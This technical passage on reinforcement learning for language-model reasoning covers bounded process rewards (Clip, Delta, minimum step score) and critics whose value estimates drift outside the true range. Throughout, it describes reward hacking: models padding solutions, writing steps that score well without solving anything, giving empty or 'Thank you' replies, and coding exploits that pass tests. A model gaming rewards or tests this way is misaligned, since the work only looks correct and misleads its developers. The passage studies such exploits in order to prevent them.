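Delta keeps the return between 0 and 6. At β = 0.1, this still allows an odds multiplier of exp(60), or about 10^26, so the cap is too high to explain the improvement. The improvement probably comes instead from the return no longer growing with the number of steps. Under Clip, the return has no lower limit, so a long series of poor steps can still make it arbitrarily negative.

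Delta's bound also applies only to the return, not to the updates. A step's reward depends on the step after it, but the algorithm credits each step only with rewards from that point on. Gao and colleagues show that the update therefore reinforces each step according to its own score plus the reward for the answer, although the total return includes only the first step's score. Every step except the last is credited with its score, so some incentive to add another step remains, though it did not cause a collapse in their runs.

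Adding process rewards with both Clip and Delta gave only a small benefit over rewarding only correct answers. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, it changed MATH accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 percentage points. When the models sampled their answers instead of choosing the most likely tokens, the gains were 0.4 to 1.8 points. Clip and Delta mainly prevented the damage that raw process scores caused. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists both among current remedies for repetition and padding.

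Bounding the return is not always enough to prevent padding. Gao and colleagues also tried dividing each score by the number of steps, which turns the sum into an average. When they added enough copies of the last sentence to a correct solution, the padded version had a higher average than the original.

### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, score a solution by its lowest step score instead of the sum. Steps after the worst one get no credit from the process scores. In practice, they use a weighted average that gives almost all the weight to the lowest scores. This average always lies between the lowest and highest step scores, so its range does not grow with the number of steps.

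The table compares the methods on a solution whose five steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9. It then adds 100 steps just before the last one:

| Method | Original solution | 100 extra steps scoring 0.9 | 100 extra steps scoring 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.0 | 94.0 | 34.0 |
| Clip with a threshold of 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −20.1 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems with β = 0.001. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. The model had learned to write reasoning steps that discussed how to approach a problem, which scored well, without solving it. In an example from training, summing the scores made these opening steps more likely and the incorrect steps that followed less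 likely. Using the minimum score made every step less likely and lowered the probability of the first incorrect step most.

Training with the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The results below use each run's best checkpoint, so they do not reflect any later decline. AMC23, one of the five benchmarks, has 40 questions.

| Reward | Average accuracy | Average without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
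| Before training | 39.5% | 37.5% |
| Correct answers only | 48.3% | 45.3% |
| Minimum process score | 49.3% | 45.4% |
| Minimum process score, plus correct answers for 10% of problems | 53.3% | 46.0% |

Almost all of the last method's advantage comes from AMC23, where it solved 33 questions and the two other trained models solved 24 each. This is weak evidence that the combination is more accurate for this model, although it also had the highest average when Cheng and colleagues trained two other models. The evidence that the minimum prevents an early collapse is much stronger. Cheng and colleagues also report that training with process scores needed only about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy as training on correct answers alone.

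As with Delta, the cap is far too high to explain the improvement. Taking the minimum helps because the model can no longer raise its return by adding more high-scoring steps.

It does not correct errors in the scores. With process scores alone, the model began to exploit them at step 270. It wrote irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" or left the reply empty, and the scoring model rated these replies highly because it scored each step without accounting for the missing solution. These replies stayed within the permitted range. Including the correct answers for 10% of the problems prevented this failure.

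Another failure involved the pass/fail reward. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process scores in a run with Qwen2.5-7B, long, repetitive responses began to pass the answer check, and training collapsed within five gradient steps. Giving such responses a reward of 0 did not help much, because the model learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

### Rewards for agents that work over many turns

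Cheng and colleagues say that advanced reasoning models are commonly trained with a final correctness check on single responses, and cite DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K1.5. Xiong and colleagues analyzed multi-turn mathematics agents that also received one final reward. A final check keeps the reward range at 1, but it gives only one signal in an episode that may last hundreds of turns. Models learned faster with process scores, which suggests why developers might want to add a reward for each turn. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues tested agents that use tools over many turns, so their results do not show how much such agents would gain from per-turn rewards or how often they would exploit them.

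The minimum may work less well for agents than for written solutions. In a mathematical argument, one wrong step can ruin the answer. An agent can often undo a mistake, but a low score on turn 10 sets the minimum for the whole episode even if the agent fixes the problem on turn 15.

Potential-based rewards give credit for repairs. Suppose a coding task has ten tests and the agent earns 0.1 whenever it makes a failing test pass. It could then earn another 0.1 by breaking a test and fixing it again. If it also loses 0.1 whenever it breaks a passing test, each cycle earns nothing. Two episodes that start from the same code can then differ by at most 1 in these rewards, whether they last 20 turns or 2,000. With a final pass/fail reward added, Δ is at most 2.

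## When a learned critic exceeds the true range

The bounds on long tasks applied to the true values of states and actions. Many algorithms instead use estimates from a critic, a network that learns to predict future reward. An ordinary network's output layer can produce any number, so these estimates can fall outside those bounds. If an algorithm puts the estimates in the exponent, an error has the same effect as reward. At β = 0.1, overrating one action by 0.5 relative to another multiplies the odds of choosing it over the other by exp(5), or about 148.

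Suppose a critic in the coding task correctly gives failures 0 and honest passes 1 but gives exploits 1.5. At β = 0.1, exploits would then make up 94% of outputs instead of 10%. The odds of an exploit relative to a failure would be multiplied by 3.3 million, well above the cap of 22,026 implied by the reward's range. If true values span a range Δ and no estimate is wrong by more than e, the cap becomes exp((Δ + 2e)/β).

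### How estimates leave the range

A critic that learns only from the total rewards of finished episodes has targets inside the true range. Many algorithms instead use bootstrapping, where the target for a state is the next reward plus γ times the critic's own estimate for the next state. Murphy points out that such methods usually don't minimize any fixed objective, so a high estimate can raise the targets for later training and become even higher as a result.

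Choosing the highest estimate adds an upward bias. Suppose ten actions have the same true value, and the critic's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten is 0.31 too high on average. Q-learning uses this highest estimate in its target. If this happens in every state and γ = 0.99, the bias accumulates to 99 × 0.31, or about 30. With rewards of at most 1, no true value can exceed 100, but an action worth nearly 100 would get an estimate of about 130.

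Training a critic on off-policy data, which come from a different policy than the one it evaluates, can remove the corrections that normally stop such growth. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. The first of two states leads to the second, and the critic estimates their values as w and 2w, where w is its only weight. Every reward is zero, so the correct weight is w = 0. If training updates only the first state, each update moves w towards 2γw. With γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, w grows by 9.8% per update. Starting from 1, it passes 100 after 50 updates and a million after 148. Updating both states as often as the policy visits them would bring w back to zero.

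*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a similar 1995 example by Baird and attributes the instability to the combination of bootstrapping, off-policy learning and function approximation, which Sutton and Barto call the deadly triad. Function approximation means using a model with shared parameters instead of a separate entry for each state.

### Soft divergence in Atari games

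Van Hasselt and colleagues measured how often value estimates exceed the true range in deep Q-networks, neural networks that learn to play Atari games by Q-learning. They clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 and set the discount factor γ to 0.99, so all true values lay between −100 and 100. They called any estimate outside this range soft divergence.

They tested 336 combinations of settings on 57 games, with three runs of each, which makes more than 57,000 runs of about 20 million frames. One setting determined which copy of the network chose the best next action and which copy supplied its value for the target:

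| Method | Chooses the next action | Supplies its value | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Current network | Current network | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | Older copy | Current network | 33% |
| Target Q-learning | Older copy | Older copy | Under 33% |
| Double Q-learning | Current network | Older copy | About 10% |

Taking the target value from an older copy of the critic slows the feedback from an estimate to its own target. Choosing an action with one copy and evaluating it with another reduces the upward bias, because an error that makes one copy rank an action highest doesn't necessarily inflate the other copy's estimate of that action's value.

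Q-learning diverged in 94% of runs when it bootstrapped after one step and in 21% when it first added up ten steps of real rewards. Sampling transitions more often when their prediction errors were large raised the divergence rate from 52% to 77% for Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning. Contrary to what the researchers expected, Q-learning diverged more often with larger networks (67%, against 53% for small ones), although the best-performing agents also used larger networks.

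The estimates did not grow without limit in any run. They often passed a million and then usually fell back below 100, so someone who inspected only the final critic could miss the spike. Agents with impossible estimates generally played worse, but some Q-learning agents played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000, which suggests that the critic still ranked the actions in roughly the right order.

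These agents took the highest-valued action 99% of the time and a random one otherwise, so, unlike with a softmax policy, only the ranking of the estimates affected their behavior. A softmax policy would act as if β were ten times smaller if all the estimates were ten times too large, but it would not change if the critic overrated every action in a state by the same amount. The study shows that clipped rewards do not keep estimates in range, but van Hasselt and colleagues tracked the largest estimate rather than the gaps between actions, so any conclusion about amplification is an inference.

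In *QGRAPH-Bounded Q-Learning*, Hoppe and Toussaint (2020) confirmed soft divergence in a much smaller setting. They trained a critic on each of the 15 possible subsets of four stored transitions, with ten random seeds. Estimates were almost perfect for transitions that ended the episode, and nearly as consistent when later transitions in the data led to an ending. They varied most when the data contained a loop with no way to finish. The targets also used the highest-valued known action, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect on a softmax policy either.

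A finished answer from a language model always ends in a real reward, which should keep the critic's estimates tied to actual rewards in the same way. An answer cut off at the token limit may lack this constraint if the code uses the critic's own estimate in place of the missing final reward.

### Estimates in the exponent and estimates as a baseline

Soft actor-critic, an algorithm often used for robot control, trains the policy towards action probabilities proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q comes from the critic. Advantage-weighted regression trains the policy to imitate recorded actions, weighting each by exp(A/β), where A is the action's estimated advantage. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.5 in Q or A therefore changes the corresponding exponential by a factor of 148.

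PPO and other policy-gradient methods use the critic differently. In the simplest version, the advantage is G − V(s), where G is the return that the agent actually received and V(s) is the critic's estimate for the state before the action. The gradient of the action's log-probability is multiplied by this advantage. The average contribution of V(s) to the update is

Σ π(a|s) · V(s) · ∇log π(a|s) = V(s) · ∇Σ π(a|s) = V(s) · ∇1 = 0

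The probabilities always sum to 1, so V(s) cancels however wrong it is, as long as it doesn't depend on the action. An estimate used this way to reduce the noise in the updates is called a baseline.

A bad baseline can add a lot of noise to the gradient estimate. In the coding task, a baseline of 0.01 gives passes an advantage of 0.99 and failures an advantage of −0.01. A baseline of 50 gives them −49 and −50. The average gradient of the pass rate's log odds is the same in both cases, but estimating it equally well takes about 2,500 times as many samples with the baseline of 50. PPO also clips updates differently for positive and negative advantages, so the baseline's effect on the average gradient cancels exactly only at the first gradient step on a batch.

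Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, tested the effect of noise by adding random errors to a trained critic on FrozenLake, a small navigation game. Performance fell as the errors grew, and it collapsed when their standard deviation reached 10, compared with a typical state value of about 0.5. To tell whether a critic helps, they calculate its explained variance:

1 − (variance of G − V)/(variance of G)

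When this is positive, the method uses the critic. Otherwise it uses the batch's average return. It scored higher than both PPO and GRPO on four tasks. In mathematics, its best validation score on a test of only 32 problems was 41.6%, compared with 37.3% for PPO and 37.9% for GRPO.

A constant error in a critic's predictions does not change its explained variance. Adding 50 to every prediction leaves the variance of G − V unchanged, so a critic whose outputs are all far above 1 can still have positive explained variance on a task with 0/1 rewards. Developers therefore need to check the range of the critic's outputs separately.

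### Why bootstrapped advantages do not cancel

PPO usually calculates advantages with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which mixes the real reward with the critic's estimates for later states. A setting λ between 0 and 1 controls the mixture. For a token with n more tokens after it, a final reward R and no discounting, the advantage is

A = (1 − λ) · (V₁ + λV₂ + … + λⁿ⁻¹Vₙ) + λⁿR − V₀

Here V₀ is the estimate before the token, V₁ the estimate just after it, and so on. V₀ is a baseline, so its effect on the update averages to zero. The later estimates depend on which token the model chose, so their errors remain in the average update. With λ = 1, the later estimates disappear from the formula and the critic is purely a baseline.

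Suppose two tokens are equally good, but the critic overrates every state that follows the first one by 0.5. With 100 tokens still to come and λ = 0.95, the reward has a weight of 0.006, and the critic's estimates together have the other 0.994. The first token's advantage is therefore too high by 0.497. Training favors that token almost as if it had received an extra half point of reward, and the effect can accumulate over many updates if the critic doesn't improve.

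*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong et al., 2026) argues that a critic resists reward hacking because value estimates act as a baseline and leave the objective unchanged on average. This is true with full returns, but not with λ below 1. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) claims that even an arbitrary value function adds no bias when λ is below 1, but its derivation removes only V₀, and the last line still contains the estimates for later states.

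### Critics in language-model training

Yuan and colleagues saw the effects of such a bias when they trained a language model with PPO on competition mathematics, using a rule-based check of the final answer. The answers became much shorter and accuracy fell, although the check was unlikely to favor short answers. The cause was the critic, which started as a copy of a reward model. The reward model had learned to score only complete responses and gave lower scores to unfinished text, so the critic's value estimates rose as a response went on.

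With λ = 0.95, a false rise of 0.001 per token in the critic's estimates adds about 0.02 to the advantage of a token far from the end, but less to tokens near the end. The model learned to favor early tokens and stopped writing long chains of reasoning. This can happen even if every estimate lies within the true range.

Yuan and colleagues trained the critic on responses from a fixed policy before training the language model, and they used λ = 1 for the critic's targets while keeping 0.95 for the policy's advantages. With these changes, the score on problems from the AIME competition rose from 5.6 to 49.0.

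*VAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, adds further changes and tests each by removing it. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with the complete method scored 60% on AIME 2024, compared with 5% for ordinary PPO and 50% for DAPO, which has no critic. The score fell to 11% without the critic's preliminary training and to 33% without the separate λ for the critic's targets.

*VAPO* also raises the policy's λ for longer responses, according to the formula λ = 1 − 1/(αl), where l is the response length and α is a constant. The real reward's weight in the first token's advantage is then about exp(−1/α) for any long response. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, use the same formula with a much larger α. Here is the difference for a response of 10,000 tokens:

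| Setting | λ | Weight of the real reward for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ | 0.95 | about 10^−223 |
| *VAPO*, α = 0.05 | 0.998 | 0.000000002 |
| Shen and colleagues, α = 1.5 | 0.99993 | 0.51 |
| Full return | 1 | 1 |

In *VAPO*, the critic therefore supplies almost the entire signal for early tokens. The high score indicates that this can work with a well-trained critic, but any error in the critic then carries over to the policy almost in full.

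Shen and colleagues trained critics for models with 1.5 to 397 billion parameters. A 35-billion-parameter model trained with a critic averaged 80.5 on seven benchmarks, against 76.4 with an improved version of GRPO. About 1.5 points of the gain came from using the critic to choose prompts of medium difficulty. At 397 billion parameters, without that selection, the critic raised the average on five benchmarks from 85.1 to 87.3. Each training step took 27% to 40% longer. They did not systematically repeat training with different random seeds, and they tested only reasoning tasks, not agents that work over many turns.

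Shen and colleagues also identified a source of error that a range check can't detect. Only 5% of the starting model's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, but after 1,600 gradient steps, 61.8% of responses that long were correct. A critic trained only on the starting model's responses would learn to predict failure for long ones, even though they become more likely to be correct during training. They therefore train the critic beforehand on responses from policies of different strengths.

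Shan and colleagues are more pessimistic about ordinary critics, which output a number directly. They trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict one fixed model's success and found that larger ones were hardly more accurate. Given eight possible continuations of a solution, an ordinary critic picked the best one 20% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. A critic that wrote out its reasoning before answering picked the best one 33% of the time. In reinforcement learning, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 51.9% with the reasoning critic, 50.4% with an ordinary critic and 50.2% with GRPO. Training with the reasoning critic used about 2.1 times as much computation as standard PPO.

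These findings are compatible because Shan and colleagues measured prediction error, while Shen and colleagues measured how well the trained models solved problems, which even a rough baseline can improve. Neither team measured exploits.

### Remedies and their costs

In *Target Network and Truncation Overcome the Deadly Triad in Q-Learning*, Chen, Clarke and Maguluri (2022) study rewards between 0 and 1 and truncate the next state's estimate to between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ) before using it in a target. They prove that truncation, combined with computing targets from an older copy of the critic, stabilizes Q-learning with a linear critic, provided the data keep covering all states and actions. Truncation doesn't change the true values, because they lie inside the limits. But the remaining error can be as large as the critic's approximation error divided by 1 − γ, or 100 times the approximation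 error at γ = 0.99.

Truncation can also leave an estimate stuck near the limit. In the two-state example, where the data never correct the second state's estimate, truncating that estimate at 100 would stop the first state's estimate at 99, although the first state's true value is 0. Like reward clipping, truncation removes differences between values above the limit.

Some settings with similar names do not limit the estimates. The original deep Q-network clipped the difference between target and estimate, which restricts the size of one update. The "value clipping" in Shen and colleagues' critic restricts how far an estimate moves from its previous value, but many small moves can still take it out of range.

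A bounded output layer, such as a sigmoid for values between 0 and 1, keeps the critic's estimates within the true range, though *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) notes that such layers push values towards the extremes. With a squared-error loss, the critic also learns slowly from confident mistakes, because the sigmoid's slope is almost zero there. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes/no predictions, avoids this. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) trains a critic with cross-entropy on pass/fail results, so the optimal critic outputs the probability of success. The policy update follows the critic's gradient, and errors in that gradient still bias the update, so the method retrains the critic after every policy update.

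A categorical critic instead spreads probability over a fixed set of values and reports their average, which can't leave the set's range. Shan and colleagues' reasoning critic is similarly limited because it outputs a whole number from 0 to 10, which they divide by 10. These scores are coarse, so when they are used in an exponent at β = 0.1, a single step of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7.

Double estimators reduce the upward bias, as the Atari results show, but they need a second copy of the network. Some algorithms train two critics and use the lower estimate. If the critics' errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.2, the lower estimate is 0.11 too low on average, so the policy may too rarely choose good actions whose values are uncertain.

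Clipping the exponential weights limits the effect of the critic's errors but doesn't correct them. Suppose advantage-weighted regression clips every weight at 20. At β = 0.1, any advantage above 0.3 reaches this limit, so an estimate of 5 has no more effect than one of 0.3. Clipping also gives a good action and an excellent one the same weight if both advantages are above 0.3. Without a minimum weight, the ratio between two actions' weights is still unlimited, because a very negative advantage gives a weight near zero. Like PPO's clipping, the limit applies separately to each new policy, so five rounds can multiply an action's odds relative to an average one by 20⁵, or 3.2 million.

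Return normalization divides returns by a running measure of their spread, which keeps the critic's targets at a steady size. It changes the effective β, just as GRPO's division by the standard deviation does. It does not correct a critic whose estimates have drifted from the observed returns.

Another approach is to adjust β during training so that the policy's entropy, or its KL divergence from the reference, stays at a target. If all the estimates become ten times too large, β rises tenfold and the policy doesn't change. But the adjustment can't correct a wrong ranking of outputs. With a KL target of 1 nat, an exploit can still grow from 0.1% to 22% of outputs if the critic's estimate for it is the highest.

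An adjustable β also removes the fixed cap. If the remaining reward gaps are tiny, a controller that must reach a KL divergence of 1 nat keeps lowering β until those gaps shift the policy enough to meet the target. With a gap of 0.001 in favor of that exploit, it would lower β to about 0.0002. Treating the KL target as an upper limit and setting a minimum β avoids this. The target also has to apply to each prompt, because an average of 0.1 nats can consist of 10 nats on 1% of prompts and none on the rest.

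### Checking a critic on pass/fail tasks

If the only reward is a final 0 or 1, without discounting, the true value of every state is the probability of passing from that state, so the critic's outputs should stay between 0 and 1. Developers can record the lowest and highest outputs throughout training and the share that fall outside this range. They should check every token position, because a critic can be accurate at the prompt and wrong at later tokens.

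The limits have to match what the critic predicts. Shen and colleagues use rewards of −1 and 1, so their true values lie between −1 and 1. To choose prompts, they convert the critic's estimate to a success rate and clip it to between 0 and 1, but they compute advantages from the original estimate. Checking only the clipped number would therefore miss any violation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that PPO critics for language models often predict future KL penalties along with the reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, the upper limit is then still 1, but the true value can fall below 0. If a model is certain to fail and will accumulate another 20 nats of KL divergence, the true value at β = 0.1 is −2.

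Checking that a critic's outputs fall within the correct range catches some errors but can miss others that are just as large. If the model passes 1% of the time from some state and the critic predicts 90%, the error is 0.89, which could multiply the odds by about 7,300 when divided by β = 0.1 in an exponent. Shan and colleagues' ordinary critic had a typical error of 0.26 on familiar problems, which would multiply the odds by about 13. The range check also misses the false rise in value that shortened the responses in Yuan and colleagues' runs.

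Developers can find such errors by stopping some responses partway, letting the current policy finish each one many times, and comparing the pass rate with the critic's estimate. With 100 continuations, the measured rate has a standard error of at most 0.05. That is precise enough to reveal large errors at β = 0.1, where an error of 0.1 changes the odds by a factor of 2.7. At β = 0.001, an error of 0.001 has the same effect, and measuring a 50% pass rate with a standard error of 0.001 would take 250,000 continuations.

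Even a critic that passes this check can favor exploits. A state from which the model will certainly pass the tests with an exploit has a true value of 1, because the value is the expected reward, regardless of whether the solution is honest.
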